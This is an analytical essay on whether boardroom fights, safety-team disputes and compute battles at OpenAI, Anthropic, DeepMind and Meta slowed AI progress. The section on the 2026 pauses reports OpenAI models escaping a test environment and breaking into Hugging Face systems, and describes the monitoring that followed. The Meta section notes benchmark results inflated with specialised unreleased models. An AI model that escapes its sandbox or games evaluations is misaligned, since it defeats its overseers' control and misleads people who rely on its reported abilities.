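| GPT-3.5 (in ChatGPT) | November 30, 2022 | |
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 6, 2023 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 27 |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 17 |

The board fired Altman eleven days after the release of GPT-4 Turbo, and the next model came after a gap seven weeks shorter than the one before GPT-4 Turbo. This is weak evidence that the firing did not delay releases, since the models differ in kind and OpenAI's plans for the spring of 2024 are not public. Only a delay of several months would stand out in a table like this.

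One visible delay was to OpenAI's store for customised chatbots, which the company had planned to open in late November 2023. It told developers that unexpected events had kept it busy, and opened the store about six weeks late, on January 10, 2024. But the store sold access to existing models and had little to do with making better ones.

Less is known about whether the crisis delayed training. Altman told the Financial Times shortly before he was fired that OpenAI was working on GPT-5, but he gave no date. At the end of May 2024 the company said it had recently begun training its next frontier model. Without the schedule from before the crisis, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that run started late. OpenAI's next much larger model, GPT-4.5, came out in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4, which looks slow. However, Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that Google and Anthropic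 were also getting smaller gains than they had hoped for from new models, which a boardroom fight at OpenAI can't explain.

Even if OpenAI's researchers had got nothing done for two weeks, the delay would have been about two weeks, because training runs already under way would have continued. The crisis may have slowed OpenAI more by causing people to leave. Sutskever never really returned to work and left in May 2024, when the Superalignment team he co-led also broke up. Pachocki came back and succeeded him as chief scientist, so OpenAI kept at least some of the relevant knowledge.

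The delay could have been much longer if the directors had held firm and the staff had left. Moving 700 people to Microsoft could easily have taken months, with new contracts, rebuilt software and probably some lawsuits. But the work would have restarted, because Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology and owned the machines that ran it. Rivals would have reduced the delay to the field only a little, because OpenAI had a longer lead in 2023 than it has had recently. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was one of the first models to match GPT-4, which had come out almost a year earlier.

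The crisis may also have removed a brake, because the directors who left were the ones most willing to confront Altman, and their successors had seen what happened to them. But the new board's rules are more explicit. Since September 2024, a safety committee of the board has had the power to delay a release until OpenAI addresses the committee's concerns. KTVU reported that the committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. He told the Associated Press in 2025 that he couldn't say whether the committee had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

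In February 2025 OpenAI's new board unanimously refused a $97.4 billion bid for the company from a group led by Musk. Refusing a bid like this is easier than firing a popular chief executive because it leaves everything as it was, and nobody outside the board has to cooperate.

### The founders' quarrel of 2017 and 2018

Musk's fight with OpenAI was about who would control the company once it raised large sums. Brockman testified that the founders realized in 2017 that they needed compute most, and that a charity couldn't easily pay for it. They discussed setting up a for-profit company. Altman testified that Musk at first wanted 90% of the equity and later lowered his demand, but never below a majority. Altman also recalled that when his co-founders asked what would happen to control if Musk died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children.

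Musk says he supported a for-profit arm as long as it served the charity, and that he donated on that understanding. But he also wanted Tesla to absorb OpenAI. In emails that OpenAI's lawyer read out in court, Musk called Tesla the only way to create a counterweight to Google. Brockman testified that he feared the research would become secret and that Tesla's self-driving program would take it over. In February 2018 Musk told the staff that he was leaving. When Josh Achiam, a researcher, objected that racing to build human-level AI would be unsafe, Musk called him a jackass. That December Musk wrote that OpenAI had no chance of mattering against Google's DeepMind without a drastic change, according to Quartz (2026).

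OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Musk had given $38 million in all. The quarrel with him may have sped OpenAI up, since a richer sponsor replaced a difficult one.

The founders were already discussing a for-profit arm before they fell out, so the quarrel can't have created the need for one. It did affect when the arm was created and who controlled it. If they had agreed in the autumn of 2017 to share control, the for-profit company might have existed more than a year earlier. The dispute also left OpenAI short of money in the meantime. By OpenAI's account, another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries when Musk withheld funds. Altman testified that Musk's exit had put OpenAI in a very difficult place, though he was a defendant trying to show that Musk had abandoned it.

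The dispute could also have ended with Musk staying and OpenAI remaining a nonprofit. In September 2017 Musk told the others either to go and do something on their own or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. If Musk had stayed, any for-profit arm would still have needed his consent. His departure removed that requirement. Brockman had written in his journal that August that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon", and Musk's lawyers used the journal against him.

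The extra money also took some time to matter. OpenAI built GPT-2, described in February 2019, before the for-profit arm existed. GPT-3 was the first of its language models to run on a large cluster that Microsoft provided. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to Altman, over two and a half times everything Musk had donated. So the break probably sped OpenAI up from about 2020, perhaps by years, compared with a charity in which Musk still had a veto. It probably slowed the company by about a year compared with an amicable deal in 2017. The second comparison follows the test more strictly because it removes only the conflict, but the negotiations had gone so badly that such a deal is hard to imagine.

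The effect on the field is even less certain. Microsoft wanted to catch up with Google and might have invested in another lab. Musk started his own frontier developer, xAI, but only in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT had given him other reasons to do so.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind, a London lab, wanted to escape the control of its rich owner, Google. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never disclosed. For several years DeepMind's leaders negotiated for a separate legal structure. One idea was to use the legal form of a nonprofit, because they thought that no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021, citing people familiar with the matter, that Google had ended the talks the month before. A review body made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's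 work instead.

If the plan had succeeded, DeepMind's directors might have been able to refuse Google the use of a dangerous system, but they would still have had trouble paying for one. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off a £1.1 billion debt that year. An independent DeepMind would still have needed Google's money and chips, so Google could have stopped most of what DeepMind wanted to do without a seat on its board.

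The independent body was never set up, and the argument over it doesn't seem to have stopped any research. DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, in Google's data centers in November and December 2020, while the talks were still going on. It also produced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, that year. The negotiations must have taken up some of the leaders' time, and DeepMind's separateness caused other problems for Google, which had a second AI lab of its own. But nobody has pointed to a project that the negotiations delayed.

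### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders tried to settle such questions in the company's charter. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. At first the trust could elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise in steps to a majority (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). By October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, the trust had the right to elect four of seven.

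Anthropic's trustees can't stop a model themselves. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They advise the company on major decisions and choose directors who could stop a model. Under the charter in force before the share sale, Anthropic also had to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, presumes the warning was meant to let the trust act through its directors. The trust agreement was secret when loops wrote. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions, but on terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

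The trust's majority was also weaker in practice than on paper. One of its four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May 2026, which left three directors chosen by the trust. The other three were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president, and an investor. According to loops, the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have decided a vote that split along those lines.

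The filing adds a check on the trust. When the trust picks one particular director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the question to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a reprint of a Reuters article for which Anthropic declined to comment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's staff would get a formal vote on one board seat, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to overturn a decision about who ran the company.

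Through a company they own together, the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. If most of them can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. A quarrel among the founders therefore can't deadlock a shareholder vote, though it could still delay everything else they run. The share disappears once their jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's power has no end date, so it should matter more as the founders leave.

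There is no public record of the trust, or the directors it chose, stopping a release, a training run or a deal. That could mean the trust is weak, that it gets its way in private, or that it agrees with the founders. Its independence is also open to some doubt. One trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's head of global affairs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

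The trust has not yet had to oppose the founders in public on anything important, and a dispute over speed would be a difficult first test. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Directors who wanted to stop that work would face opposition from the founders and from staff who own shares in a company that Reuters expected to be worth $1.5 trillion. OpenAI's staff had much less at stake when they forced out most of that company's board in five days.

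## Safety teams, compute and release dates

Safety teams, the staff who find, measure or try to reduce the dangers of a lab's models, can argue about speed every week, while a board sees only the biggest of these arguments. Safety teams could slow capability work by using chips that it would otherwise get, by delaying a release or a training run, or by persuading the company's leaders to go more slowly. Under the fifth step of the test, a delay that leaders are persuaded to adopt is a policy, however bitter the argument was. A safety team therefore counts as an unplanned brake only if it causes a delay that the lab's leaders didn't choose.

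### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.) OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date to the work over that time (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

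The team lasted less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between the quarterly meetings, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Murati helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

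Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike then wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members within the company. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work. They put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about future ones.

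That summer OpenAI told US senators in a letter that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company and was still keeping the commitment. The 2023 announcement gives this some support, since OpenAI described the team there as its main research bet and said it expected many other teams to contribute. But the announcement also introduced the pledge and the team in the same sentence, so it isn't surprising that people close to the team thought the chips were meant for it. OpenAI didn't deny in the letter that the team had received far less than a fifth.

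Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five backed Leike and said it got worse after the November 2023 crisis, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman. They said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about chips, and that he had no role in directing the team after Thanksgiving. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Both accounts could be right if the shortage existed from the start and worsened after the crisis.

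If OpenAI turned down the safety team's requests for compute from the start, the cause was its ordinary way of dividing chips, and the boardroom fight explains little. If the refusals began in December, the fight redirected compute from safety to other work. OpenAI's quarterly budgets for 2023 and 2024 would settle the question. The six sources had lost the argument and had reason to blame the company's leaders, but their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the team never received the promised 20% of compute.

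### What the pledge would have cost

By the formula for lost chips, a lab whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year falls about three months behind if it loses 20% of its capability compute for good. Losing 5% puts it about three weeks behind. It's hard to know which figure applies, because OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year with most of the compute in the last year.

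The words "secured to date" mattered even more than the schedule, because they fixed the amount at a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in 2023 while its total was growing fast. The table assumes 2.5-fold growth and compares constant use of that whole fifth with constant use of a quarter of it, which corresponds to 5% of the 2023 total a year.

| Date | Whole fifth: share of compute | Delay | Quarter of it: share of compute | Delay |
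|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 20% | 13 weeks | 5% | 3 weeks |
| July 2024 | 8% | 5 weeks | 2% | 8 days |
| July 2025 | 3.2% | 2 weeks | 0.8% | 3 days |
| July 2026 | 1.3% | 5 days | 0.3% | 1 day |

A company can meet the exact terms of a promise like this while giving up only a small share of its compute, by leaving most of the contribution until last. Suppose OpenAI had used 1% of its 2023 compute on the problem in each of the first three years and the other 17% in the fourth. By then its total compute would have been 15.6 times as large as in 2023, so that 17% would have been about 1% of what it had.

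The true delay could be longer for two reasons. First, "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Second, the pledge was a share of all compute, not just the compute used for capability research. If half of OpenAI's chips were serving customers and the whole fifth came out of research, research would have lost 40% of its chips and fallen 29 weeks behind at first. But chips that go to a safety team aren't always lost to capability work, because some alignment research makes models more useful. For example, safety researchers helped develop the training with human feedback that made ChatGPT possible.

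The team seems to have received about 1% to 2% of the compute, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. That would have delayed capability work by four to eight days, or less because the chips were old. So this conflict didn't slow OpenAI down. OpenAI may have gained as much as three months in 2023 over a company that kept the most generous version of the same pledge, though the gain would have shrunk to about five weeks by the following summer.

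### Release dates and shorter tests

OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its training, and said it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned. Its leaders chose to wait, and part of the delay went to ordinary product work.

Later reports describe less time for testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had fit its tests of whether GPT-4o could cause catastrophic harm into one week, to meet a May launch date its leaders had set. Three people said safety staff felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch was stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people, reported that testers of the newest models were getting days, while some testers of GPT-4 had been given six months. One tester said some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said automation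 had made its tests more efficient, which is plausible, but automated tests are probably worst at finding problems that take two months to notice.

OpenAI's models may sometimes have reached users before a safety review, or without one. Rosie Campbell testified in the *Musk* trial that Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed. She thought the model posed little risk but wanted the company to set a strong precedent. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had wrongly told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. This is weak evidence, because Molo only asked an expert witness to assume it and the case ended without a finding on it.

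In July 2025, a week before OpenAI planned to release a model whose weights anyone could download, chief executive Sam Altman postponed it to allow more safety tests, especially in what he called high-risk areas. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, explaining that a company can't withdraw such a model later. OpenAI released it on August 5, about three weeks late. Altman announced the delay himself and would have had the same reason for it even if no one on his staff had complained, so it looks like company policy rather than a result of internal conflict. The postponement of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 came while US officials were reviewing the model's security risks, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), and wasn't a safety team's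 doing either.

None of these delays stopped OpenAI from training its next model.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems. One was an unreleased model that OpenAI has never named and has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). On August 7 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in another upcoming model, Astra. Critical is the top level in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy from December 2023, and covers models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*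 (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason.

This time some capability work stopped too. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security rules. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted that run on August 28 but still held back some smaller experimental runs. If the hold on the largest run began soon after the company disclosed the Hugging Face incident, it lasted between four and eight weeks. Smaller training continued in the meantime, so the lab's overall delay was probably shorter.

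OpenAI's leaders decided on the pause under a rule they had published, so it fails the fifth step of the test. It is unclear whether safety staff pushed them into it. At a security conference that week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", which sounds like a shared decision. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that researchers were concerned because the problem was more widespread than they had first thought. Andrew Freedman, the head of the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more researchers would have left without a pause. Several safety leaders had already gone, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

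Shipper and Freedman are both outsiders, and the hack would be enough to explain the pause without any threat to resign. OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team in late July, days before the framework that team had applied led to the pause. Former members may well have run the Astra tests from their new teams, but the pause doesn't seem to have required a dedicated team with a veto.

Monitoring may cause the longer-lasting delay. In response to a break-in, OpenAI now requires automated systems to watch its strongest models during reinforcement learning and during tests that involve tools. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run a model) being monitored. If that inference made up half of OpenAI's capability compute, the monitors would use about 9% of the chips, and the formula gives a delay of about five weeks. That share of chips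 would be several times what the Superalignment team reportedly got after a year of requests.

OpenAI's pause probably slowed the field very little. Anthropic kept going, arguing that the safeguards in its risk report made a pause unnecessary. The two companies had similar scores on Epoch AI's index that summer. If OpenAI's unreleased models were ahead, the pause delayed the field by at most the few weeks Anthropic needed to catch up, and if Anthropic's were ahead, it caused no direct delay.

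On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also describes the decision as the company's own. A lab that shelves one version loses the sales from it but can use most of the same research in the next. The September pause in training that Altman and Brockman described in their essay would have been a greater loss.

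### Promises to slow down

Safety staff who persuade their leaders to be careful usually want the promise in writing. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, persuaded OpenAI's leaders to add a clause to the company's charter. It would have made OpenAI stop competing with a rival, and help it instead, if the rival came closer to safely building human-level AI. Private notes that Amodei took at the time, which Tech Brew describes from the New Yorker's reporting, show that the clause was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he found out that Microsoft had received a veto over any merger with such a rival, which made the clause nearly useless. Amodei now runs a competitor to OpenAI, but he wrote the notes before that rivalry existed.

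Anthropic made a stronger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The safety staff who measured a model's abilities could therefore, in principle, have stopped a training run with a test result.

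On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back even if its rivals did not. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the recommendations unilaterally. The company argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might find the highest safeguards impossible to put in place without help.

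The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that nobody else is about to have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it has a significant lead. The second is when its competitors can all make such a case for their own models. It will then wait until it can make an equally strong one. A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

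The first commitment fits the formula for field delay rather well, since a pause that outlasts the lead hurts the leader more without delaying the field much longer. But the lead has lately been only a few weeks, which may not be significant, in which case the commitment would hardly ever apply.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision. Otherwise they only hear about it afterwards. This gives the trust a veto in the kind of dispute about racing where a brake would matter most. However, Anthropic's leaders can propose changes to the policy, and the board needs only to consult the trust before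 approving them. Anthropic released three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

It is hard to say how much the old promise slowed Anthropic. The company activated stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 and said that they came at reasonable cost. It also said the policy made staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, which is a mild brake and a planned one. The requirements that could have stopped a training run applied to higher levels of ability, and Anthropic rewrote the policy before its models reached them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company was giving up on hard barriers to release and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still preferred an open retreat to quietly breaking the promise later. Anthropic's announcement describes no internal disagreement, so the revision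 shows a change in policy but is not evidence of internal conflict.

### Do safety teams have any power to slow a lab?

Around the time of that revision, people on an online AI safety forum argued over what safety teams can achieve. One writer compared a frontier lab to a power-seeking animal with a few shallow instincts for responsibility. The writer argued that a lab will fund safety research while it is cheap, and its staff may sincerely believe in it, but the lab will weaken or drop safety whenever it seriously conflicts with advancing capabilities. Examples included the Superalignment team's missing chips, Anthropic's shifting policy and the departures from OpenAI. The writer could think of only one case that was hard to fit this view, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Another participant added a milder one, the OpenAI board's firing of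 Altman.

A participant who seems to work at a lab replied that time is the labs' scarcest resource. Capability researchers hate safety reviews that delay their releases, but they mind much less if safety staff take 5% of the compute, and less still if a separate team does good work without getting in their way. Safety staff can therefore get a lot by trading, as long as they don't ask for delays. Someone else objected that a team that never affects the schedule is mostly good publicity for the lab, and that OpenAI had dissolved the one team whose claim on compute was big enough to matter. The reply was that breaking the 20% compute pledge had hurt OpenAI too, because the bad publicity outweighed any gain, and that the board crisis explained why OpenAI broke it.

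The claim that giving up 5% of compute delays a lab much less than a 5% loss of speed is only partly right. By the formula, a lab that permanently gives up 5% of its chips falls about three weeks behind and stays there. A lab that does everything 5% more slowly loses about two and a half weeks in the first year and as much again in each later year. The two delays are therefore about the same over one year, and giving up chips is much better only if the arrangement lasts longer. Giving up chips looks better still if progress depends more on researchers' ideas than on compute, as it may now.

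Both views imply that a safety team will usually lose if it tries to delay a launch against its leaders' wishes. They differ on whether a team that makes modest requests can keep its compute. If the trade view is right, a team that avoids delays should keep a steady share of compute even when chips are short, and a team that forces a delay should lose some of its share afterwards. If labs treat safety work as disposable, its share should shrink before every big training run, however cooperative the team has been. Several years of quarterly budgets from two or three labs, including the requests that leaders refused, would show which view is closer to the truth. The Superalignment team's case can't settle the question, because the team asked for a lot, delayed nothing and then lost its most powerful supporter.

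The events of August 2026, which came after this debate, count against the harsher view, since OpenAI stopped valuable training and began paying for expensive monitoring. But OpenAI had just had a very public accident, the government was paying attention, and models that break out of their test environments threaten the company as well as everyone else. A better test would be a launch that safety staff asked to postpone while a rival was about to release something, with no recent accident or government scrutiny. The most useful evidence would be the staff's written recommendation, dated before the executives decided. For GPT-6.1 Astra, such a memo could show whether the executives were still planning a launch when they were first told that the model wasn't safe enough.

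## Rival teams and divided control of compute

OpenAI's leaders also turn down many compute requests from researchers who don't work on safety. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kim that the company has been short of compute for years and that its most intense internal conversations are about who gets it. These quarrels could slow frontier work, but somebody usually ends up using the chips, so the difference between lost work and redirected work matters more here than in disputes over a release.

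### How OpenAI divides its chips

Senior OpenAI executives, including Altman, split the compute between research and products such as ChatGPT. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen then divide the research share. Every one to two months they review and rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet, as Chen explained in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). The research staff numbered about 500 at the time. Researchers who want to start their own projects apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a reprint of a Financial Times report from early 2026.

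Chen said people are creative about making "backroom deals" for chips. Milgrom and Roberts would count the time spent on those deals as an influence cost. Chen thought the hardest part of the job was telling people that OpenAI couldn't fund their projects.

He also said that more compute goes to exploring new ideas than to training the models OpenAI releases. Epoch AI's estimate supports this: most of the company's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models. So most of the competition for compute is between experiments. A team that loses may never find out whether its idea works, but the next big model stays on schedule.

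Because only two people rank the projects, OpenAI can move chips quickly, and few others have a veto. But if neither of them believes in a researcher's idea, the researcher has nowhere else in the company to take it.

### Tworek and Pachocki

Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Several people close to the company said that researchers working on anything else were often refused computing credits, or got too few to show whether an idea worked. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent tests.

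Chen rejected this description. He said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that weren't tied to any one product.

Both accounts could be accurate, because the staff complained about the type of research and Chen answered about its time horizon. Hundreds of long-term projects about language models would fit Chen's description and still leave the Sora team short of chips. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown of credits by subject, which would show how far the two sides disagree.

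The best-documented dispute involves Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him said the leadership rejected his requests for more chips and staff, leading to a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with his scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026 after seven years, saying he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI.

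This sounds more like a conflict over beliefs than over goals, since both men presumably wanted more capable models. Another experiment could have settled it, but that needed chips, and Pachocki, who doubted the idea, helped decide who got them. He may have been right, since most new ideas in AI fail and someone has to turn down most ideas when chips are scarce. But when an idea is turned down, there is no result to check the decision against.

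By the test, this was redirection, and some of it looks permanent, since OpenAI later shut down video generation in 2026 and concentrated on a single "super app" for business and coding, as interviewer Alex Kantrowitz put it to Brockman in a transcript on Versolexis.

The gain for language models was probably small. If projects unrelated to language models had used a tenth of OpenAI's research compute and lost all of it, language models would be about five weeks ahead of where they would have been, according to the formula for lost chips and the threefold yearly growth of OpenAI's compute spending. If the share was a fifth, the gain would be 11 weeks. The code red can't explain OpenAI's next strong model. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, and Chen had said a few days after Gemini 3's release that OpenAI already had internal models that performed as well as Gemini 3.

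How much the refusal delayed continual learning is much harder to estimate. If Tworek's approach would have worked, OpenAI lost however long it takes him or someone else to show that, and if it would have failed, OpenAI lost nothing.

### Wang against Cox and Bosworth at Meta

Meta had two AI groups that competed for chips. FAIR, which Mark Zuckerberg and the researcher Yann LeCun set up in 2013, did fundamental research. A newer generative AI group built the Llama language models. Former FAIR researchers told Fortune (2025) that their lab had been slowly declining and got less computing power than the generative AI teams. Meta said it doesn't comment on how it allocates compute.

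In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which most reviewers thought was a dud. LeCun later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder. He said Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group. LeCun isn't a neutral witness, since he was leaving Meta and had never believed that language models would lead to human-level AI. But Fortune (2026) reported that Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of the model to raise its scores.

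Zuckerberg then spent $14.3 billion on a 49% non-voting stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its 28-year-old co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Wang's team of highly paid recruits, TBD Lab, moved into a closed-off space beside Zuckerberg's office. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times that Zuckerberg wanted to keep the lab away from the company's bureaucracy (Tan, *Meta’s new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company*).

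In a feud that made headlines that autumn, chief product officer Chris Cox and chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth wanted Wang's team to train its new model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve the company's feeds and advertising. Wang argued that Meta should catch up with OpenAI and Google before it worried about products. The New York Times also reported that Meta had asked Bosworth to cut $2 billion from the proposed 2026 budget of his division, Reality Labs, which makes smart glasses and virtual reality headsets, and that the money would go to Wang's team. Meta disputes this, according to Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025). According to *Reports*, Keegan and Molla's summary of the same coverage, Meta said only that the budget wasn't final.

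If the story is true, $2 billion moved toward frontier work, only about a seventh of what Meta paid for its share of Scale AI. The dispute, which critics described as chaos, may therefore have given Wang more chips.

Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that by November 2025 LeCun had told colleagues he was leaving to found a startup. His exit was a loss for Meta's fundamental research, but it probably did little to slow the company's work on language models, because other people built them and he thought they were the wrong approach.

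Meta released Muse Spark, the first major model from Wang's lab, on April 8, 2026. A month earlier, the New York Times had reported that the release was postponed, according to Peers in *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market*. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called Muse Spark the company's most credible AI model yet. Version 1.1 followed in July, and by August the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Meta's best model above Google's best released model.

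The upheaval delayed Meta's next model by perhaps three months at most, in a year when the company replaced the leaders of its AI work and hired a new team. Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark in April 2026. Those releases are a year apart, but the largest Llama 3 model came out in July 2024, and counting from then shortens the earlier gap to about nine months. Meta could also make up for some of what it lost by copying from other companies. According to Keegan and Molla, Bloomberg reported that Wang's researchers trained their next model partly on the output of models from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba.

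The quarrel with Cox and Bosworth had no visible effect on that schedule. Wang sat next to Zuckerberg, who reportedly spent much of his time with the lab. The disruption affected everyone else. Fortune (2026) described staff who felt whiplashed, and a new Applied AI unit that pulled in engineers in March 2026 for data collection that some of them found mind-numbing. This redirection of staff was still going on when Muse Spark came out.

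### Google Brain and DeepMind

Until 2023 Google divided most of its AI research between DeepMind in London and Google Brain in California, and the two labs had different cultures. 94040's *Google* quotes a former engineer who told WIRED that Jeff Dean, who oversaw Brain, "let people do their thing", while Demis Hassabis's DeepMind "felt like an army".

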